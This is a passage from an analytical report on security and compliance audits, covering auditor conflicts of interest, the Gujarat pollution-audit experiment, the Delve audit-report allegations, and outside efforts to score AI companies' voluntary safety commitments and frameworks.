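Nearly all of these organisations had passed an earlier assessment, but in 2023 about six in seven had at least one control missing. Full compliance is a strict measure, because one late scan is enough to fail it. On average, the organisations still had more than 95% of the controls in place.

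Verizon and five other firms that carry out PCI DSS assessments supplied the data. They earn money from companies that worry about staying compliant, although the figures come from completed assessments rather than an opinion poll. Verizon does not claim that they represent all organisations. The percentages it gives for the 12 groups of requirements all fit a sample of 63, so the 14.3% would be nine organisations. Even if those 63 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 25%.

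The year-to-year changes are even less reliable, because the mix of organisations varies. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributed the improvement in 2020 largely to the Asia-Pacific region's share of the data rising from 9.3% to 23%. Verizon suggested that the work of moving to a new version of the standard partly caused the drop in 2023. There is no official count to check these figures against. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) explained that the council, which writes the standard, does not enforce it and has no visibility into the survey results.

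The results for individual requirements are more useful than the headline figure because they show which controls lapse. In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirements for encrypting card data in transit, which staff can largely set up once. Only 47.6% fully met those for regularly testing their systems. The check with the most failures, at 38.5%, was whether the organisation had carried out its vulnerability scans, and 24.6% failed the requirement to install security patches on time. Testing, scanning and patching all have to be repeated. In addition, 27.7% failed to maintain an inventory of the systems in scope, the list from which an auditor would draw a sample.

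In 2017, attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a known flaw that its staff had failed to patch, and exposed the personal data of 147.9 million people. *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* (Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, 2025) reports that Equifax held an ISO 27001 certificate at the time, even though the standard requires organisations to monitor and deal with such flaws. Equifax's subsidiaries had relied on the certificate and did not carry out proper security reviews of their own.

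### Adopting a standard for show

Some organisations with certificates never intended to follow all the rules. Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations certified to ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Managers had formally adopted its rules on documentation and top management commitment but deliberately kept to informal practices that broke them. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of decoupling in 1977, but here an outside body also certified the formal policy. The study can't show how common the behaviour is, and a quality standard creates more paperwork for managers to resent than a list of security controls might. Georgiev and Georgiev recommended making the standard more flexible. That seems sensible where a rule produces only documents, but it would be a poor response to a company that doesn't patch its servers.

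Organisations can become more sincere about adopting a standard over time. Danylak and colleagues found in interviews that organisations often sought a certificate under outside pressure and came to use it to improve their own practices over repeated rounds of maintenance. Much of that maintenance was dull, such as going through the audit report issue by issue, or checking whether a changed product or procedure still met the standard and updating the documents. Danylak and colleagues concluded that earlier research had focused too much on preparation for the first audit. They also noticed that companies gave more positive accounts than auditors did, and suspected that the companies willing to talk were the more successful ones.

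What managers tell their staff about the certificate may matter too. In an experiment, Danylak and colleagues asked 437 participants to imagine working for a certified cloud company where a colleague shares a password to save time and money. Participants who thought that breaking the rules would endanger security were more afraid, and fear strengthened their intention to comply. Those who thought it would drive customers away were less inclined to comply, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Intentions in an imagined scenario are weak evidence of how people behave at work. Still, the result is awkward for companies, because winning customers is a major reason they get certified. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) studied 97 Finnish technology firms and found that the 35 with ISO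 27001 certificates promoted them on websites and in annual reports and press releases.

### Whether certified organisations are safer

The best evidence that certification helps comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme built on five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, its board signs it off, and a certification body verifies it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

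Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The National Cyber Security Centre has since reported that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim, a figure from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. A government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presented the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works.

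The difference in claims could also mean that careful organisations are the ones that apply. Pye Tait Consulting asked certified organisations how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these answers suggest that the certificate changed little and that most of the difference in claims existed before certification. The evaluators suspected, probably rightly, that respondents were flattering themselves. In interviews, some described weaknesses they had discovered only through the scheme. One large employer learned that it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their working life, and said that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring them.

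An 80% fall in claims means that uncertified organisations claim five times as often as certified ones. By a rough calculation, carelessness alone could explain this only if careless organisations were at least five times as common among the uncertified and claimed at least five times as often as careful ones. For the 92% figure, both ratios would have to be at least 12.5. Differences that large are possible, but carelessness is more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it. If certified organisations received free insurance while the others paid for it, that could also distort the comparison, because those that paid may have had more reason to expect a claim.

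In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of certified organisations said they first applied mainly because a government contract required it. Caution was not what led them to apply, although firms that win government contracts may be better run than most. Comparing their claims with those of similar firms whose contracts did not require certification would be a much better test. Pye Tait considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose a quicker comparison of certified and uncertified ones. It did not match the two groups, and it could not sample the certified group at random because it reached them through certification bodies.

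The evidence for the controls themselves is stronger. Pye Tait cites research by Such and colleagues, who analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the five controls would mitigate 99% of them. In their later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137 applicable vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. So a firm that installs missing controls to get certified very probably reduces its risk. Certification itself probably reduces risk by less than 80%, since some firms would have had the controls anyway.

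Cyber Essentials prescribes specific controls, so it can expose gaps that a management standard such as ISO 27001 leaves open. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and some respondents may not have known the answer. But the result is consistent with the design of ISO 27001, which lets an organisation narrow the scope or accept a risk that Cyber Essentials would require it to address.

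### ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to organisations that develop or use AI. To earn a certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and consider their effects on individuals and society. It must also review these measures regularly and correct what goes wrong. The audit follows the same cycle of document review, examination of practice and annual visits. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025.

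The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether any particular model is safe. The standard does not limit dangerous capabilities, require tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or set a minimum level of protection for model weights. The company decides which risks it will tolerate, and the auditor checks that the company has a process for making these decisions and follows it. Two companies could both earn the certificate while tolerating very different risks.

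Scope and sampling work as they do for ISO 27001. Amazon's first certificate covered four named services, and a certificate for a commercial service does not necessarily cover the team training the company's next model. A company may promise in its safety framework to test every powerful model before release. An auditor who inspects a sample of records once a year could confirm that the company has a procedure for these tests but miss a release that skipped them.

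## When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

An honest auditor with a narrow scope and a few days on site can overlook a missing safeguard. Auditors may also have a financial reason not to look very hard. In most security audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, while the customers who rely on the result have no say.

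### How the conflict works

A small software vendor may need a SOC 2 report before its largest prospective customer will sign a contract. The vendor asks several accounting firms for quotes. Delay costs it money, so it prefers a firm that is cheap and quick, and it has little reason to seek one known for finding problems. If the auditor it hires finds that a third of former employees still have working accounts, the auditor can qualify its opinion, but then the vendor may lose the sale and the auditor may lose next year's fee. Or the auditor can accept a weak excuse and issue a clean report. The customer never sees the auditor's working papers, so it can't tell whether the auditor tested 25 accounts or none.

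An auditor gains from an undeserved clean report when

R + c > p × L

where R is the future business it keeps by pleasing the client, c is the money it saves by skipping tests, p is the chance that somebody finds out, and L is what the auditor then loses, such as its licence or its reputation. If R is $20,000, c is $5,000 and L is $500,000, leniency pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 5%. Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that skips tests can undercut one that does them, and the customers can't see the difference.

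Few auditors would consciously make this calculation, but the bias need not be deliberate. Research by Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

Companies can now buy compliance software from a vendor that also supplies template policies, collects evidence and recommends an auditor. If one vendor sends an auditor a hundred clients a year, the auditor risks losing all of that business in a dispute with the vendor, and R in the example rises to $2 million. Leniency would then be profitable even if discovery were certain, unless L rose as well. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns auditors about agreements with such vendors that limit the auditors' freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. In 2023 the American Institute of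 Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) observed that some vendors' websites listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. Accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) warned that the push for high-volume work could reduce quality and objectivity.

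### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether this conflict corrupts audits, and whether anything can be done about it, comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

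The rules already contained several safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and the regulator distrusted the reports so much that its review of them was mostly a formality. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

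Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try different rules over two years. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new arrangement:

| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
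| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced visits to re-check 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Towards the end of the second year they also re-checked plants under the existing rules, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare each auditor's reading with a second one:

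Δ = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

A negative Δ means that the auditor reported less pollution than the re-check found. Under the existing rules, the average Δ was −0.30, and in 29% of audits the auditor reported a plant as below the legal limit when the re-check found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new rules, the rate of false passes was 23 percentage points (80%) lower, at about 6%.

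Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where it was under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be explained only by the new rules attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

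In terms of the inequality, random assignment removed most of R, since an auditor's report could no longer win or lose it a plant's business. The re-checks raised p, and the accuracy payments raised L. The higher fee did not remove the temptation to skip the work and keep c, but it let an auditor do the work without losing money. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could undermine the higher fee by paying the auditor on the side, and re-checks alone would be weak if a reputation for leniency still brought in business.

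The experiment introduced the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each change contributed. There is non-experimental evidence that the second year's accuracy payments helped on their own. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year under either set of rules, a problem that better incentives for auditors don't address.

### How far the result carries over to security

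Security auditors face the same conflict of interest, and I expect the effect to be in the same direction, though Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The size of the effect in security audits is much harder to infer from their findings.

Pollution is unusually easy to re-check because two competent people who sample the same chimney within a fortnight should get similar numbers. In security, an inspector can similarly re-check whether a server is patched or whether every account requires a second factor to log in. A judgement, such as whether management considered the right risks, is harder to re-check because two honest auditors could disagree. Re-checks also mean letting another outsider into sensitive systems.

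Someone must also have the power to impose the rules and act on the reports. Gujarat's regulator could penalise polluters, in the worst cases by having their electricity cut off, and the factories cleaned up because a truthful report was likely to have consequences. A SOC 2 report is voluntary, no authority assigns the auditors, and it goes to customers who may only want a document for their files. Even a truthful report would give a software company much less reason to fix anything if those customers never read it.

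### Trust seals

Lax certification can attract untrustworthy applicants as well as mislead the public. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman examined the seals that websites pay for and display to reassure visitors. He compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for problems such as spam and unsafe downloads. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without its seal.

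Edelman argues that a reputable site gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot and can get one because the checks are superficial. BBBOnline, a rival scheme, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its certification seemed more useful. TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy practices, so a site could have earned it and still sent too much email. Nearly 95% of the certified sites also passed. Still, the comparison is a useful counterweight to the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, where certified organisations made far fewer claims. Whether certified organisations are more or less careful than others depends a good deal on how hard the certificate is to get.

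### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, sells software that is supposed to get companies through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar schemes in days. It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and in 2025 it raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* reported that Delve had more than 500 customers, and Delve claimed more than 1,700 by March 2026.

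In late December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email. The sender said that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to clients' confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to clients that human error had exposed a document containing links to draft reports. He said that the accusations were false and that clients' audit reports were valid.

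In March 2026 a pseudonymous employee of one client, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, published a long analysis of the files, written with people from other clients. There were 575 of them, made up of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type II, the kind that covers a period of months. The analysis found the same text again and again:

| Text in the leaked reports | Reports that contain it |
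|---|---|
| The same sentence about software that scans devices | 493 of 494 |
| The same ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 |
| A conclusion that there had been no security incidents | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| A conclusion that no significant changes had occurred in key roles | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| A conclusion that no customer had left | 259 of 259 Type II reports |

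From this and other evidence, deepdelver inferred that Delve was writing the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms were signing them without real checks. Some drafts contained test results and a favourable opinion before the client had supplied a description of its company. Test entries in the spreadsheet, such as "sdf", also appeared in the matching reports. One client had replaced the standard description of its systems with its own detailed one, but the controls and conclusions in its report were the same as everyone else's.

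The repeated descriptions prove little, since companies that buy the same templates will have the same sentences. The repeated test results are harder to explain. Suppose each company had a 99% chance of having no significant change in a key role during the period. The chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. At a more realistic 90%, it would be less than one in a hundred billion. This assumes that the companies' chances were independent, but no plausible correction would make the result likely. It seems very likely that somebody copied these conclusions without asking each company.

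That does not show that nobody tested the controls. An auditor could have tested everything else properly and carelessly left a template sentence in place. The leaked files were also drafts, although deepdelver compared several with the published versions and reported that only the auditor's digital signature differed. The auditors' working papers could settle the question, but they are not public. The leaked files also do not show which safeguards were missing at any particular client.

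The analysis relies here on the author's experience at a company that used the platform. By this account, the platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and let the company publish a page of security measures before it had done any work. More than half of those measures were not in place. The company adopted policies that its staff knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them, and said nothing when a customer's security questionnaire came back with false answers. The platform had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 included, after the company mentioned a competitor. These are unproven claims from an unhappy customer, but the author had little reason to invent the parts that make the author's own employer look bad. Those parts describe a buyer that wanted a quick, cheap report and asked few questions until other companies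 did.

In its March 20 *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it issues reports or fabricates evidence. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions, that overlapping text is normal where clients adopt a standard set of controls, and that its templates are only starting points. But by Delve's own description, clients receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. The dispute is therefore over what the drafts contained and what the auditors did afterwards. The statement did not explain why untested drafts would include test results.

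Kaushik went further in a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing, "We moved quickly to scale and as we did, fell short." He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free repeat audits to all active customers and halting any automation that touched audit workflows. He was admitting that something was wrong with the process, which is well short of admitting fraud. He also said that someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the files look as they do.

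Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying that the two had "parted ways". Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one. Investors can distance themselves from a company to protect their reputations without knowing whether the accusations are true, so neither investor's response is evidence about the audits.

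Delve's clients had a more awkward problem because their own customers had relied on the reports. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), which Scape published the day after it learned of the accusations, told customers that Scape's security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. That may well be right, but customers had wanted an audit so that they would not have to rely on Scape's word, and with the audit in doubt they had to rely on it again.

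The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. As a professional body, it can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that license accountants. Its notice, still posted in June 2026, included no findings.

### Who checks the assessors

A government can try to keep weak auditors out of the market by vetting them first. For its CMMC programme, the US Defense Department made assessment firms meet 12 requirements before they could certify contractors. It left ten of these for a private organisation, the Cyber AB, to check, and used its own assessors to help check the firms' security.

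*Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (DoD Inspector General, 2025) reviewed 11 of the authorised firms. All 11 had met ten of the 12 requirements. But the Cyber AB had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the quality control lead was certified. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead on staff or under contract.

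The department was asking contractors to prove their compliance to these firms, but it had no process of its own for checking that the Cyber AB had authorised only qualified firms. In the terms used for safeguards, the firms' qualifications were "not shown" rather than "not done". The finding doesn't show that any firm was unqualified or had wrongly passed a contractor.

The Cyber AB's funding may also have mattered. It worked for the department under a no-cost contract, while candidate firms paid it an application fee and an activation fee. If it depended on those fees, it had a conflict of interest similar to the auditor's, because it lost an activation fee whenever it turned a firm away. The inspector general blamed the lack of quality assurance, not the fees. When the report came out, one of its ten recommendations was closed, officials had agreed to four but not completed them, and five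 were unresolved because officials had disagreed with them or had not fully addressed them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Random assignment addresses the conflict directly, because a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor if somebody else chooses. The evidence for it comes from the Gujarat package. Gujarat already required rotation, a milder measure that makes companies change auditors every few years, when 29% of audits contained a false pass. Under rotation, a new auditor still wants to be hired by the next client, so a reputation for leniency still helps it win work. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory rotation for the auditors of public companies in the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

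Randomly assigning security auditors would require an authority that keeps a list of qualified auditors and can make companies accept the one they get. The Defense Department could do this if it brings back compulsory outside assessments, but it would need enough assessors and would have to match them to systems they understand. Nobody has comparable authority over SOC 2, though a group of large customers could agree to accept only reports from auditors they had assigned.

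Pooled fees stop the client from withholding payment over a bad result. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment does not show who would pay for a permanent scheme. The obvious way to fund one is a levy on every company that needs a certificate, though companies that now pay for the cheapest audit would presumably resist it. New York's attorney general secured a more modest reform in 2008, when credit rating agencies agreed to take payment upfront. That makes it harder for a client to refuse to pay for a rating it dislikes, but the client can still hire a different agency next time.

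Re-checks are probably the easiest part of the package to copy. Because auditors repeat themselves, a small number of re-checks can go a long way. If an inspector re-checks a share *q* of reports at random and an auditor has falsified *k* of them, the chance that at least one false report comes up is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If 20% of reports are re-checked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of having it re-checked, and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. For a firm that signs 250 worthless reports, that chance is more than 99% even if only 2% of reports are re-checked. These are the chances of being caught only if a re-check would expose the falsehood, which is more likely if the inspector examines the systems rather than the auditor's paperwork.

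Accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA advised reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, they may compare several files, often about five. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. The audit firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished audits.

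Comparing reports during peer review should catch a firm that copies nearly everything. If nine in ten of its reports are copies, five picked at random will almost certainly include at least two that match. If only one in ten is a copy, the chance is about 8%, although comparing reports with the previous year's would improve it. Peer review also happens after reports have been issued. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review, so its owner could close it without ever being reviewed. Lema AI is a vendor, and its argument is based on the rules, not on a count of firms that have done this.

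The AICPA also has specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. By its own assessment, this programme, which dates from the mid-2010s, has improved the work of both firms and reviewers. The AICPA also planned to contact reviewers early, from June 2026, whenever they were due to examine a firm with SOC 2 clients. It has not yet shown whether this finds more bad audits.

The United States responded to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which placed the auditors of public companies under a private, non-profit overseer, the PCAOB. The PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 in which an auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. A one-year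 improvement could reflect better audits, gentler inspections or a different selection of files. Still, the PCAOB inspects audit files and publishes a count of these cases, while nobody publishes a comparable count for SOC 2.

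## Scoring AI companies' commitments from public evidence

The White House set up no way of monitoring whether AI companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to it in 2023. By contrast, a defence contractor has to answer to its customer, and a software vendor that wants a SOC 2 report has to hire an auditor. Outsiders have to judge the AI companies by the documents they publish, and several groups have used these to score or grade them. A low score can mean either that a safeguard is missing or that the company has never described it in public.

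### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments range from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images. The three-page White House document that contains them doesn't specify what would count as keeping any of them.

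The researchers therefore split the commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions each based on a word-for-word excerpt from a commitment. Scoring 16 companies on these required 480 judgements. For each judgement, the researchers searched the company's own blog posts, technical reports and policies up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every question, giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

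The third commitment, on protecting model weights, became three indicators. Three companies fared as follows:

| Wording of the commitment | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | 0: no evidence found | 1: describes how it secures weights on its cloud service | 1: describes two-party controls and other measures for protecting weights |
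| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | 0: no evidence found | 0: no evidence specific to its Nova models | 1: its safety framework indicates that it has one |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | 0: no evidence found | 0: no evidence found | 0: mentions tools for managing access, but not access to weights specifically |
| Score | 0% | 33% | 67% |

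Anthropic probably does not let all its staff access the weights of its models. It scored zero on the last question because this was not clear enough from its documents.

OpenAI did best overall, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple worst, with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The average was 52.3% in the full version of the paper. In the shorter conference version, Wang and colleagues give 53.3% in the results and 54% in the abstract. Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it and none earned all three points. (The conference version also gives 22.9% for this commitment, which can't be right. If eleven companies have no points and the other five have at most two each, the highest possible average is 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.)

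Companies that don't make audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Excluding them from that commitment's scores would lower the overall average from 52% to about 49%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, with an average of 74% against about 40% for everyone else. But membership itself could earn two of the 30 points, because the forum exists partly to share information about risks. That accounts for up to seven percentage points of the difference.

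The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the judgements. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers mainly blamed the wording of the commitments for the disagreements. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it.

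### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise. In terms of the bounds introduced earlier, it is an unknown and not an absence. The full version awards 251 of the 480 points, which leaves 229 unknowns:

0/480 ≤ gap ≤ 229/480

The companies may have failed to implement anywhere from 0% to 48% of what they promised. For model weight security, where they earned 8 of 48 points (an average of 17%), the range is 0% to 83%. That average is compatible with every signatory guarding its weights well, or with most of them hardly guarding them at all.

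A zero is more informative when the company promised to publish something. The sixth commitment was to report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks. If the researchers searched properly and found no such report, the company hasn't kept that part of its promise, whatever it does in private. Amazon, for example, mentioned that it had attacked its own models to test them but did not publish the results. The companies missed 40 of the 112 points for public reporting. Counting those 40 as absences raises the lower bound for all 480 points from 0% to about 8%.

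The upper bound may be too low, because a score of 1 doesn't prove that a company kept its commitment. Anthropic received its point for a secure environment based on its own description of its security, which no outsider had inspected for the study. MORSECORP also described its own security, and its score of 104 was badly wrong. The study measures how much of its promise each company has documented, so if some of the documents are inaccurate, more than 48% could be missing.

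Wang and colleagues concede that the companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. They argue that scoring the companies on public evidence is still fair, because the companies made their commitments in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own documents also lets each company improve its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues cite as a model a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but they don't accept such a list as proof that a company has met its commitments.

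Secrecy is easier to justify for model weights than for most of the other commitments, because details could help a thief. Companies may also not be free to reveal what they have told a government in confidence. The researchers accept this, but note that each of the three points was earned by at least one company. That is a strong reply, because the indicators only require companies to disclose facts of little use to a thief, such as having an insider threat programme. Companies don't have to reveal which behaviour sets off the programme's alarms, which would help a thief much more. However, a company can also earn the point by publishing a sentence about a programme that barely exists.

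The companies don't always offer even that sentence when asked. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask how they had met the commitments. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described encryption of customers' data and the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but did not mention model weights. Asked about weights, Google said it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. Neither reply made clear who could access the weights.

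The same commitments also applied to very different companies. Some signatories largely don't develop models and so may have few weights to protect. Their zeros lower the average but don't show that they neglected a safeguard. Earning a point also doesn't show that the White House commitments changed what a company did. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

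### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

A promise to publish something is much easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not already published one would do so before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

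By METR's count, three of the original 16 companies had a detailed framework in August 2024, and all three had published it before making the commitment. By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the 20, including ten of the original 16 and two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. At least one of the twelve, xAI, had only a draft until August 2025, well after the deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance rules without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count both as failures,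 which gives eight out of 20. If both are counted as unknown instead, the gap is between 6/20 (30%) and 8/20 (40%). This range is far narrower than the one for model weight security, even though the companies are just as secretive.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the signatories, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies submit a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that regulators can read but the public can't. A framework the public can't read would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

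### Scoring the text of a framework

Once a company has published a safety framework, outsiders can judge what it promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. The individual criteria carry different weights.

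One criterion is whether the framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. The researchers gave 0% if a framework did not mention the matter, 50% if it covered it moderately well and 100% if it could hardly be better, with four other possible scores in between. They marked down non-committal phrases such as "we may consider".

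The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies' frameworks did not clearly put an executive in charge of risk, and the median score for that was zero. Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest score on each criterion, which gave 54%. So a company with the median score could triple it by copying commitments its competitors had already made.

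These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation developed its safety practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration, not as what AI companies can achieve today. A score of 18% reflects only what a company has declared, not how much it has implemented. A company with strong practices would score badly if its document promised little, even if it kept every promise. A company could also raise its score by adding strict promises that it didn't intend to keep.

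Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores. They also disclose a conflict of interest, as they did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework. G42 came third, with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Even if they did not favour G42, its score may show only that it took SaferAI's advice, because advisers will naturally help to write a framework that meets their own criteria for a good one.

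### The AI Safety Index

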